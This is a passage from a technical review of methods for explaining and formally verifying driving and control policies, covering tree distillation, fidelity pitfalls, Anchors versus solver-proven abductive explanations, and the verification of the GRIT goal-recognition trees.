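ORCAID's clear advantage is that its models are smaller than Cubist's on all nine tasks. The paper also claims better fidelity than existing methods, which is hard to reconcile with its own results because Cubist has the lower error on seven tasks. The evidence on readability is weaker still, because six language models, not people, judged how easy the rules were to understand. The rules for Half Cheetah contain 3,215 conditions and coefficients, too many for a person to read in practice. The paper leaves checking the rules against safety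 requirements to future work.

### Recent work on driving

There seems to be little work from 2025 and 2026 that extracts rules from a driving network and then verifies them. The closest example is *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a highway simulator with two or three lanes. Its decision trees describe a "shield", a separate component that blocks unsafe actions. They use conditions such as the car's lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle, and one resulting rule forbids a lane change when another car is alongside. The trees can therefore explain why a lane change was blocked, but not why the network selected it.

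*Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) describes a doctoral project that extends interpretable methods to a simulated highway, where one agent learns to drive irrationally to test the others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) extracts a tree from a control network and mentions driving only as a possible application.

### How an average misleads

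For a network that chooses from a list of actions, fidelity is the share of test frames on which the surrogate and the network choose the same one:

fidelity = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*T*(*xᵢ*) = *N*(*xᵢ*)]

Here *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the test frames, *T* is the tree, *N* is the network, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions are equal and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical case, a tree agrees with the network on 9,800 of 10,000 frames, so its fidelity is 98%. Only 100 frames matter for safety, because they show a pedestrian on or near the crossing. If 60 of the 200 disagreements fall among those 100 frames, the tree agrees with the network on only 40% of them, compared with 98.6% of the other frames.

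If the network brakes on exactly those 100 frames, a tree with the single rule "never brake" would score 99%, higher than the tree that gets some of the braking right.

A test set can also contain fewer distinct situations than its frame count suggests. At 20 frames a second, 100 frames cover five seconds of driving and perhaps a single pedestrian. It would be more informative to report fidelity separately for the dangerous frames, along with the number of encounters they came from.

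The Inverted Double Pendulum results in the table show a similar effect with continuous actions. ORCAID and Cubist have the same average error, but one surrogate earns 103% of the network's reward and the other 69%. Small deviations can topple the pendulum, so it matters when they occur. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) also warn, in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, that a single surrogate may mimic the original on average but struggle in more dynamic situations. Yet according to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), most extraction methods still only minimise the distance between the two policies' behaviour and, unlike VIPER, do not use the value of each action.

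Most disagreements between the tree and the policy do not always occur in dangerous states. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of theirs occurred when a drone was within two grid cells of another. This is reassuring only if drones are that close fairly often. If such states made up 1% of the total, the tree would disagree with the policy in about 15% of them, compared with 2.1% overall.

### Why a proof about the tree does not cover the network

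Suppose a solver proves that the tree brakes in every state where a pedestrian is at the crossing and the crossing is less than 30 m away. This property holds for the network only if the network also brakes in all of those states. Fidelity cannot establish that, because it only measures agreement on sampled frames. For example, the tree could brake on all 100 dangerous frames in a sample while the network brakes on only 40. The proof about the tree would still be correct, but the vehicle would fail to brake in the other 60.

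A fault in an extracted tree may also be absent from the original network. When Bastani and colleagues found the state in which their simplified-Pong tree could lose, they checked the original network and found that it did not have the same fault. They add that they had "no way of knowing" whether the network had other faults.

Farooq and Iqbal give a formula that does connect the two. Let *p* be the probability that the tree causes a collision during a run of *H* decisions, and let *ε* be the rate at which the network disagrees with the tree. The two behave identically until their first disagreement, and the chance of any disagreement in the run is at most *Hε*. Even if every disagreement led to a crash, the network's collision probability would therefore be at most

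*p* + *Hε*

With 200 decisions and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the second term is 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

The problem is far worse for driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a network that drives in a simulator at 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour. At 98% fidelity, the second term for an hour's drive is 1,440. To reduce it to 0.01, the tree and the network could disagree on at most one frame in 7.2 million. Showing this by sampling, at 95% confidence, would take about 21.6 million independent frames with no disagreements. That is 300 hours of driving if every frame is independent, but consecutive frames are not, so the test would take much longer.

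Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks themselves through 10,000 simulated episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of them, compared with the 0.3% calculated for the trees extracted from the networks. This is decent evidence about the networks in that simulator, but it would be just as strong without the trees.

A surrogate can still help to find faults in the network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which looks for an input on which a system fails. A proof about the tree does not carry over to the network, but an engineer can replay the tree's counterexample on the network in seconds to see whether the network fails too. ORCAID also uses rules to find faults. It mirrors a rule, for instance from left to right, and makes the network obey the mirrored version. If the reward goes up, the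 network has probably failed to learn a symmetry. In driving, this might reveal that a network handles pedestrians from the left better than those from the right.

### Driving with the surrogate

If the extracted tree replaces the network after training, a proof about the tree's rules is also a proof about the system's decisions, because those rules are the program that runs. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) proposes its trees for this use and tests some of them on traffic-signal control. Engineers can also repair a fault by editing the tree, as Bastani and colleagues did.

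The first drawback is lower performance. In the table, ORCAID's surrogates lose between 8% and 22% of the network's reward on six tasks and 16% on the Inverted Pendulum, though the surrogate does slightly better than the network on the Inverted Double Pendulum. The tree's performance also depends on the network it copies. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that VIPER fails on tasks where that network has learned a bad policy, and estimated that VIPER needs roughly 4.7 million extra simulation steps.

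Complicated behaviour also needs a big tree. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree nearly matched the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rule behind a decision in such a tree, but people cannot work through a deep one. A solver may be able to verify a tree with thousands of nodes even when the tree is too large to be a useful explanation.

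For a vehicle, the hardest requirement to meet is probably the one on inputs, because a tree cannot sensibly split on individual camera pixels. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* suggests that a neural network could handle perception and a tree could plan the path. That arrangement gives up the end-to-end design, and the proof still assumes that perception is correct. A manufacturer that has tested the original network over millions of kilometres would also have to start again, because those tests did not cover the tree.

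### Bounding the disagreement

The alternative is to keep the network and prove that it stays close to the surrogate everywhere in a region, not just on samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a definition of this kind for simplified versions of a network. Adapted to a surrogate *T* and a network *N*, it requires that

|*T*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)| ≤ *δ* for every *x* in the region

where *δ* is a fixed tolerance. If engineers can also prove that the surrogate would remain safe with any error up to *δ* added to its output, the network is safe too. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this argument in the opposite direction. It begins with a controller designed to tolerate a bounded disturbance, trains a network to imitate it within that bound, and so transfers the controller's guarantees to the network.

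Suppose the surrogate at the crossing brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m away. At 50 km/h, after the half-second delay, the vehicle has about 23 m left and needs to brake at 4.2 m/s² or more to stop in time. The network can therefore brake up to 1.8 m/s² less hard than the surrogate, so a proven *δ* of 0.5 would be small enough but 2 would not.

To prove such a bound, engineers can divide the region into small cells and use a verification tool to compute the range of the network's possible outputs in each. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes this step. The engineers would then compare each range with the surrogate's output in the same cell. The number of cells makes this difficult. With ten slices per input, two inputs need 100 cells and seven need ten million, and a camera image has far more than seven inputs. Farooq and Iqbal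 note that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Trees pose another problem because their output jumps at thresholds. If the surrogate's braking goes from 0 to 6 m/s² at exactly 30 m, a network whose output varies smoothly must pass through the values in between, so the two will differ by at least 3 m/s² somewhere near the threshold. That exceeds the permitted 1.8 m/s², however well the surrogate fits. Engineers would have to treat a narrow band around each threshold separately and prove that the vehicle is safe there whatever the network does.

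Sampling takes less computation. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) uses repeated queries to estimate the lowest fidelity anywhere in a region, rather than the average. The result holds only with a certain probability, so it could miss a small area where the explanation and the policy disagree.

Anyone who can bound the network's outputs over a whole region might also check the safety property directly on the network, without the surrogate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) did this for adaptive cruise control, where a network keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, using small networks with two or four layers of 64 units. The check found regions of states in which the four-layer network chose wrongly, including one that led to a crash. After retraining, the method certified the network as safe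 everywhere except in a remaining region, which an emergency braking system could cover.

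## Checking the rule given for a single decision

A rule that explains why a vehicle braked at 14:03, unlike a surrogate for the whole policy, has to hold only for inputs that share certain facts with that moment. An engineer can check it by sampling such inputs and counting how often the model still brakes, or by proving that the model brakes on all of them. Sampling works on almost any model, but proof has so far worked only on small ones.

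### How Anchors grows a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known sampling method. It runs the model on chosen inputs and needs no access to the model's internals. An anchor is a rule about part of the input. As long as the rule holds, changes to the rest of the input almost never alter the decision.

Let *f* be the model, *x* the input to be explained and *A* a rule that *x* satisfies. Anchors generates variations *z* of the input that also satisfy *A*, and estimates the rule's precision:

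prec(*A*) = **E**[ **1**[*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)] ], with *z* drawn from *D*(*z* | *A*)

*D*(*z* | *A*) is the distribution of samples that satisfy the rule, and the inner bracket is 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of all samples to which the rule applies:

cov(*A*) = **E**[*A*(*z*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*z*)

Since a finite number of samples gives only an estimate of precision, Anchors accepts a rule if

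P(prec(*A*) ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Ribeiro and colleagues set *τ* to 0.95 and *δ* to 0.05. The decision therefore has to stay the same on at least 95% of samples, with a 5% risk that a worse rule passes because of sampling error. Among the rules that pass, Anchors selects the one with the highest coverage.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input. For a vehicle that braked at a crossing, the first candidates might be "pedestrian at the crossing", "raining" and "car ahead". Anchors estimates the precision of each and draws most of its samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best, adds one more condition to each, and repeats. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every fact about *x* applies only to *x* and is trivially precise.

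The rule for a decision near a boundary can require most of the facts about the case. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor, the rule explaining that prediction, used nine of the 12 facts about him. A driving model outputs a trajectory, not a category, so engineers must first define which trajectories count as the same decision, such as all those that stop before the crossing.

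*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anchors can take several hours to produce a single explanation in some settings. Their method stores half-finished rules and adapts them to similar inputs, which made Anchors 8.74 times as fast on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model.

People seem to find the rules easy to apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict an income model's outputs, answering only when they were very confident. Without explanations, the students answered 80% of the time and were right in 55% of those cases. After seeing one anchor, they answered 43% of the time but were always right. The test cases were ordinary, so the study provides little evidence about rare exceptions.

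### Where the samples come from

A rule's precision depends on the distribution *D*. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the values that the rule mentions and copies the rest from a randomly chosen row of a dataset. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier version of the work, used the same sampling method.

The choice of test frames can determine whether a rule is accepted. Suppose a network brakes only when the car ahead brakes, which happens in 97% of recorded frames with a pedestrian at the crossing but in only 10% of all frames. An engineer who tests the rule "pedestrian at the crossing" on those pedestrian frames will measure a precision of 97% and accept it. Anchors would take frames at random and add a pedestrian to each, so it would measure a precision of about 10% and reject the rule.

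The disadvantage is that some of the resulting inputs make no sense, such as a pedestrian at a crossing on a motorway that has no crossings. The problem is worse with images, because Anchors keeps some patches of the picture and lays another image over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call the results for a picture of a beagle "admittedly bizarre". The network still recognised a beagle underwater or with a human body. This is informative about the network, but precision measured on such pictures is weak evidence of how often the rule would hold on a road.

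### An exception in 1% of samples

Even with realistic samples, a precise rule can be wrong when it matters most. Consider a planner that runs this list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, pull over.
2. Otherwise, if a pedestrian is at the crossing, brake.
3. Otherwise, carry on.

The vehicle brakes for a pedestrian, and the explanation is "pedestrian at the crossing, so brake". This is the condition in rule 2, but it does not guarantee braking, because rule 1 takes priority. If emergency vehicles appear in 1% of samples, the explanation has a precision of 99% and passes the 95% threshold. It fails whenever an emergency vehicle is present, and the planner then steers towards the roadside, where a pedestrian may be standing.

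Anchors might accept the rule without sampling an emergency vehicle. If the decision is the same in every sample, 59 samples are enough to show with 95% confidence that a fixed rule is at least 95% precise, and there is a 55% chance that none of the 59 contains an emergency vehicle. Taking more samples would not help, because the rule does meet the threshold. A threshold of 99.5% would catch this exception but not one that occurs in 0.1% of samples, because rarer exceptions lower the rule's precision less.

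Selecting rules for high coverage makes this problem worse. Adding "no emergency vehicle approaching" would correct the rule but reduce its coverage by 1%, so Anchors selects the shorter, incorrect version. Engineers could put an emergency vehicle in half of the samples, which would lower the rule's precision to 50% and make Anchors add the missing condition, but they would have to know in advance which exception to look for.

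Two anchors that can apply together but prescribe different actions are a warning sign, and they can be found without that knowledge. "Emergency vehicle approaching, so pull over" is also an anchor, and both anchors apply when a pedestrian and an emergency vehicle are present. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, and recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold if one occurs. For a vehicle, it would be worth searching for these pairs.

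### Sufficient and abductive explanations

Proof does not depend on how often an exception occurs. Let *v* be the input at the moment of the decision, and let *S* be a set of its features, such as the presence of a pedestrian. *S* is a sufficient explanation if, for every possible input *x*,

*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *S* implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

A set of features *S* is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. A single counterexample, however rare, disproves sufficiency. The set of all features is always sufficient, but useless as an explanation. An abductive explanation is a sufficient explanation from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

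*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) explains why an algorithm can find an abductive explanation by testing each feature only once. If fixing a set of features guarantees the decision, fixing more features still guarantees it. So if no single feature can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee, no group of features can be removed either.

The algorithm starts with all features fixed at their actual values and tests them one at a time. It lets a feature take any value while a solver looks for an input that changes the decision. If the solver proves that there is none, the feature stays free. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again.

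Here is the algorithm applied to the planner above, on a rainy day with a pedestrian at the crossing and no emergency vehicle:

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Pedestrian; no emergency vehicle | Proof that the planner always brakes | Leave out rain |
| Pedestrian | No emergency vehicle | Counterexample: with no pedestrian, the planner carries on | Keep pedestrian |
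| Emergency vehicle | Pedestrian | Counterexample: with an emergency vehicle, the planner pulls over | Keep "no emergency vehicle" |

The abductive explanation is "a pedestrian is at the crossing and no emergency vehicle is approaching". It includes the condition Anchors would leave out.

A decision can have several abductive explanations. Suppose rule 2 also makes the vehicle brake for a red light, and the light is red while the pedestrian is at the crossing. The explanation will cite the red light if the algorithm releases the pedestrian first, and the pedestrian if it releases the light first. Both explanations are correct, so an investigator who wants to know whether the pedestrian mattered should ask for every abductive explanation. The algorithm also has to release features one at a time, or use a test that covers their joint effect, because two features that are each unnecessary on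 their own may be critical together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. The pedestrian and the red light are such a pair.

The algorithm does not necessarily find the smallest explanation. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), finding the smallest sufficient explanation of a general neural network belongs to a class of problems that is probably even harder than the verification queries.

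An explanation that uses measurements such as speed and distance may hold only for their exact values. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses a definition in which a released feature can take any value between its lower and upper bounds, but a fixed feature keeps its exact value. Under this definition, the explanation "the crossing is 27.4 m away and the speed is 13.9 m/s" guarantees nothing at 27.3 m. To get a condition such as "less than 30 m away", engineers first have to turn the measurement into yes-or-no features. This is natural for tree-based models, which already compare measurements with thresholds.

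### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation answers the question of what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. It is a set *Y* of features that can change the decision while everything else stays the same. Formally, some input *x* exists for which

*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* outside *Y*, and *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*v*)

and no smaller part of *Y* would do. For the original planner, "pedestrian" is one contrastive explanation, because the vehicle would have carried on if the crossing had been empty. "Emergency vehicle" is another, because the vehicle would have pulled over if one had been approaching. In the version with the red light, the pedestrian alone no longer counts. The pedestrian and the red light would both have to go.

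Every abductive explanation includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In the red-light example, the contrastive explanations are {emergency vehicle} and {pedestrian, light}. Taking one feature from each gives {emergency vehicle, pedestrian} and {emergency vehicle, light}, which are the only two abductive explanations. Marques-Silva notes that researchers use this relationship to list all the explanations of a decision.

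The contrastive question, what would have had to be different for the decision to change, is often more useful to a crash investigator because it can be asked about a vehicle that failed to brake for a pedestrian. If the only answer is that the car ahead would have had to brake, the model was not responding to the pedestrian. However, any different decision satisfies the definition, so the investigator should specify that the new decision must be to brake.

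### Needless conditions in a tree path

The usual way to explain a decision tree's output is to list the conditions on the path that led to it. Those conditions are always sufficient, because any input that meets them reaches the same leaf. Some may be unnecessary, though, since a tree has to test its conditions in some order.

A decision tree might first check for a pedestrian and brake if there is one, and otherwise check the light and brake if it is red. When the vehicle stops at a red light with nobody at the crossing, the path reads "no pedestrian and red light, so brake". The absence of a pedestrian is irrelevant, because the tree would also have braked if someone had been there, but a reader could easily conclude that it mattered. Testing the light first only moves the problem to the pedestrian path, which then reads "no red light and pedestrian, so brake".

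Marques-Silva gives an example of a decision tree path that tests five features when two are enough to guarantee the prediction, so 60% of the conditions are unnecessary. The tree was built by an algorithm designed to produce optimal trees. In the worst case, a path can include every feature when one would be enough. Solvers can compute abductive explanations of trees efficiently, so engineers can remove the unnecessary conditions before anyone reads the paths.

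In an ordered list of rules, the conditions of the rule that applied can be insufficient to guarantee the prediction and also include an unnecessary feature. In another of Marques-Silva's examples, the second rule applies because features 2, 4 and 6 are all true. These are not sufficient, because the first rule might have applied instead. Feature 2 is also unnecessary, since a later rule would give the same prediction without it. The correct explanation consists of features 3, 4 and 6, although feature 3 does not appear in the rule that applied.

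### Solver checks of Anchors

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, were the first to check Anchors' rules systematically with a solver. They translated boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, into logical formulas. The solver then searched for an input that satisfied Anchors' rule but received a different prediction from the one the rule explained. They used five datasets, none of which concerned driving.

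| What the model predicts | Explanations checked | Incorrect | Mean conditions: Anchors / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 / 4.2 |
| Bad loan (Lending Club) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 / 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 / 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 / 4.4 |
| Credit risk (Germany) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 / 9.0 |

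The last column helps explain the differences. The loan model's predictions usually need only one or two conditions, which Anchors finds. The German credit model's predictions need nine on average, but Anchors stops after about two.

A rule is "incorrect" here if at least one counterexample exists anywhere, which is a much stricter standard than Anchors is designed to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for boosted trees on held-out data from three of the same datasets, and found average precisions of 96.2% for income, 99.3% for loans and 94.8% for reoffending in North Carolina. Their models differed from those in the solver checks, but the two sets of results are compatible, because a rule can hold for about 95% of ordinary cases and still have exceptions, as in the emergency vehicle example.

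Marques-Silva concludes that such methods should not be used where a catastrophic failure could occur. That seems right for a safety assessor who needs a guarantee. An engineer hunting for faults can still use an anchor as a first guess, as long as it is checked by other means.

### Whether the counterexamples are possible

One objection to these results is that a solver considers every combination of values, including many that could never occur. For an income model, it might consider a husband who has never married. If a rule's only counterexamples are impossible cases like this, the rule still holds in practice.

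Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much difference this makes. They extracted background rules from the data, such as "if the person is a husband, then he is married", and made the solver ignore any input that broke one, so an explanation had to be sufficient only for the remaining inputs. They tested three types of model on 62 datasets derived from 24 original ones.

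| Model | Anchors' rules correct, all inputs allowed | Correct with background rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.03% | 73.85% |
| Boosted trees | 13.85% | 73.0% |
| Binarised neural networks | 6.57% | 70.1% |

The objection is therefore largely justified, but more than a quarter of the rules were still wrong. Some counterexamples are also ordinary cases. Ignatiev and colleagues describe an animal classifier that labelled a pit viper a reptile. To explain this decision, Anchors produced the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also met all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

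Background rules also shorten the proven explanations. For binarised networks that predict income, the smallest abductive explanation shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0.

Some background rules about driving are beyond dispute. For example, a crossing less than 10 m away is also less than 30 m away, and a solver that treats these as separate yes-or-no features needs a rule linking them. Rules learned from recordings are riskier. If pedestrians at crossings and approaching emergency vehicles each appear independently in 1% of frames, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent frames never show both together. The extraction method could then learn that "if a pedestrian is at the crossing, no emergency vehicle is approaching". With this background rule, the solver would exclude the case where both are present, which is the only counterexample that matters, and certify "pedestrian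 at the crossing" as sufficient.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues provide a partial safeguard, an algorithm that lists the background rules an explanation relies on. A reviewer who saw this rule listed would probably reject it.

### Traffic signs and other images

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (June 2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues extended the comparison to neural networks that classify images. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). An explanation here is a set of pixels. It is sufficient if the network's classification stays the same when those pixels keep their values and all the others change slightly.

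| Method | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, sufficient explanations | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS, another heuristic method, sufficient explanations | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Verified method, sufficient explanations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anchors, mean time | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |
| Verified method, mean time | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

The objection about impossible inputs is weaker here because each free pixel could change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, and 0.001 for photographs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.01 is hard to see. But the combination of changes that fools the network may still be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the results do not show that a vehicle would often misread a sign.

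Proofs of this kind calculate a range for each class's score. In a small example from the same paper, a network with three inputs gives class 2 a score of 46 and class 1 a score of 15. If inputs 2 and 3 stay fixed and input 1 varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 2 lies between 46 and 55 and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22. Because the ranges do not overlap, inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient for the network to choose class 2.

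Calculating the ranges takes a long time for larger networks, so Bassan and colleagues first merge neurons that behave alike and widen the ranges to allow for the error this introduces. Any explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they check whether the counterexample is real and restore some neurons if it is not. This reduced the average time for a traffic sign from 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours.

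The proven explanations are hard to read. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the explanation for a traffic sign contained an average of 231 of the image's 1,024 pixels. An engineer can use such an explanation to see which part of the sign the network relies on, but a passenger or a court could not use it as a rule.

### How far proof is from a driving model

The largest network in that comparison, the one for photographs, has about 4.2 million weights, judging by its layer sizes, and the traffic-sign network has about 0.6 million. Boumazouza and colleagues have since made such explanations much faster to compute by using approximate ranges to release many pixels at once. For one traffic-sign network, their method took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 for the leading earlier method, and its explanations were slightly smaller on average. They also explained a small network of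 the widely used ResNet type, which they believe was a first for such a complex design.

Vision-language-action models typically have billions of weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the photograph network. Their inputs are also larger, with about two million pixels in a single high-definition camera frame compared with 1,024 in a traffic-sign image. At the 10 seconds per pixel that Bassan and colleagues needed, explaining one frame would take about eight months, even if a larger network took no longer to check. Faster methods shorten this, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) still reports that verification tools do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

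Proof is much more practical for a planner that chooses manoeuvres based on a short list of facts. Ignatiev and colleagues checked explanations of boosted trees with 9 to 21 features in an average of 0.05 to 1.33 seconds, depending on the dataset. Proof is also practical for some neural networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Its method needs far fewer solver queries than checking every feature in turn, and each query involves only a small part of the network. A manufacturer that used either type of planner could prove why the planner decided to brake, but the proof would assume that perception was correct.

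## Proving properties of a rule-based model with a solver

A solver can also check a property, which is a general statement about a model, such as "if a car is in the left-turn lane, a left turn is the most probable prediction". A proof of a property covers every input the model can receive. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example from driving, using a model that predicts where other vehicles are heading. A vehicle waiting to pull out of a side road needs such predictions because an approaching car will leave a gap only if it is about to turn off.

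GRIT consists of decision trees trained on recorded traffic. Unlike VIPER's trees, they do not imitate a network, so proofs about them apply directly to the predictions.

### How GRIT makes a prediction

For each exit that a vehicle could legally reach, GRIT computes nine features: the length of the path to the exit, whether the vehicle is in the correct lane for it, the vehicle's speed, acceleration and angle in its lane, and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front and of any oncoming vehicle.

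A separate tree then gives each exit a likelihood. This starts at 0.5, and every branch on the way to a leaf multiplies it by a weight learned from the recordings. At Heckstrasse, a German T-junction, one leaf of the "straight on" tree applies to vehicles that are in the correct lane for going straight on (weight 1.97) but point more than 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, to the left (weight 0.30). Their likelihood is

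0.5 × 1.97 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29

The correct lane raises the likelihood almost to 1, and the angle cuts it to less than a third. This explanation of the likelihood is faithful because the model calculates the likelihood directly from these weights.

The final prediction also depends on the other exits and on how often vehicles took each exit in the recordings. GRIT combines these using Bayes' rule:

P(*g*) = *L*(*g*) π(*g*) / Σ *L*(*g*′) π(*g*′)

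Here *L*(*g*) is the likelihood of exit *g*, π(*g*) is its prior (its frequency in the recordings), and the sum is over all reachable exits. The two weights therefore explain the likelihood of 0.29 but not the probability that GRIT reports.

### Turning a tree into logic

To give a tree to a solver, engineers create a true-or-false variable for each node, which is true if the input reaches that node. The part of the tree described above becomes:

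- *N*₀ = true
- *N*₁ = *N*₀ and "in the correct lane"
- *N*₂ = *N*₁ and "angle greater than 0.05"
- *N*₃ = *N*₁ and not "angle greater than 0.05"
- if *N*₂, then *L* = 0.291

*N*₀ is the root, which every input reaches. Each branch adds a condition, and each leaf sets the likelihood. The engineers encode the trees for the other exits in the same way and add Bayes' rule. They also require shared features, such as speed, to have the same value in every tree.

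They then add the negation of the property they want to prove. Suppose the property is that a vehicle in the straight-on lane, angled 0.1 radians to the left, always has a straight-on likelihood below 0.3. Its negation is that such a vehicle can have a likelihood of 0.3 or more. The lane and the angle make *N*₂ true, which fixes the likelihood at 0.291 and contradicts the negation. No input satisfies all the formulas, so they are "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. If some input did satisfy them, the solver would return it as a counterexample.

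Some properties compare two situations, such as the same vehicle in and out of the correct lane. For these, the engineers encode two copies of the input and require every feature except the one being compared to be equal.

The encoding has to match the model exactly. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies the same method to models that predict ground movement in earthquakes. Those models add a constant stored separately from the trees, and they round numbers to 32 bits while the solver calculates exactly. An encoding that ignores either detail describes a slightly different model. Kumar ran every counterexample on the real model to confirm it. A successful proof produces no counterexample to run, so engineers also need to compare the encoding with the model on ordinary inputs.

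### What the solver found

| Property | Where checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the left-turn lane, a left turn is the most probable | Heckstrasse | Proved |
| In the straight-on lane, straight on is the most probable | Heckstrasse | Counterexample |
| In the straight-on lane, straight on has a probability above 0.2 | Heckstrasse | Proved |
| As a vehicle nears the junction, the more probable of two exits does not become less probable | Heckstrasse, approaching from the east | Counterexample |
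| Being in the correct lane for an exit never lowers its likelihood | 47 trees at four junctions | Proved for 43 |
| If a vehicle has stopped, an oncoming vehicle never lowers the likelihood of an exit that crosses its path | 47 trees at four junctions | Proved for 44 |

The solver took an average of 65.2 milliseconds to check one property on one tree, or about three seconds for all 47 trees. Brewitt and colleagues inspected the four failures of the correct-lane property and judged the predictions reasonable. In one failure, a vehicle was in the wrong lane for a turn but moving slowly, as if it might turn anyway.

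These properties are narrower than their descriptions suggest. The oncoming-vehicle property is described as covering any oncoming vehicle, but the printed formula compares only an oncoming vehicle at a distance of 20 with one at 100, while the vehicle in front is exactly 100 away and has a speed of exactly 20. The formula printed for the left-turn lane also swaps the two exits, which turns it into the straight-on property that failed. This is probably a misprint, but an assessor should still ask for the formula that the solver received, because the proof applies to that formula and not to its description.

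### The vehicle in the straight-on lane

In the counterexample to the straight-on property, a vehicle is in the straight-on lane, 78 m from the straight-on exit. It has a speed of 0 and an acceleration of −1, and it points 0.031 radians (1.8 degrees) to the left. Another stationary vehicle is 33 m ahead.

| | Straight on | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.04874 | 0.9242 |
| Probability | 0.2014 | 0.7985 |

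The likelihoods alone would give a probability of about 0.05 for straight on. The priors raise it to 0.20 because they favour straight on by nearly 5 to 1.

Brewitt and colleagues conclude that the model is right and their property was wrong, since a slow, braking vehicle that points left may well be about to turn left. This is debatable, because the vehicle may be slowing for the stationary one ahead, and at 1.8 degrees it would drift only about 3 cm sideways for every metre travelled. The tree also handles the angle strangely. If the vehicle pointed slightly further left, at 0.06 radians, it would reach the leaf described earlier and its straight-on likelihood would rise from 0.049 to 0.291, when it should fall if pointing left is a sign of turning left.

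The combination of zero speed and negative acceleration is also odd. It might occur at the instant a vehicle stops, but the solver does not model physics and would have returned it even if it were impossible. As with explanations of single decisions, engineers can add background rules to exclude impossible inputs, provided those rules are true.

After this failure, Brewitt and colleagues tried a weaker property, that a vehicle in the straight-on lane always has a straight-on probability above 0.2. The solver proved it, but the margin is small, since the vehicle in the earlier counterexample has a probability of 0.2014. The result also depends on the priors, which come from the traffic in the recordings. If they had favoured straight on by 4.7 to 1 instead of 4.8 to 1, the same vehicle's probability would have fallen below 0.2.

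### Repairing the model or correcting the property

When a property fails, either the model or the property may be wrong, and the solver's result does not show which. Engineers can check recordings of real vehicles whose data reached the same leaf as the counterexample to see which way they went. If most turned left, the property needs correcting. If most went straight on, the model needs repairing. If hardly any vehicles reached that leaf, the engineers need more data.

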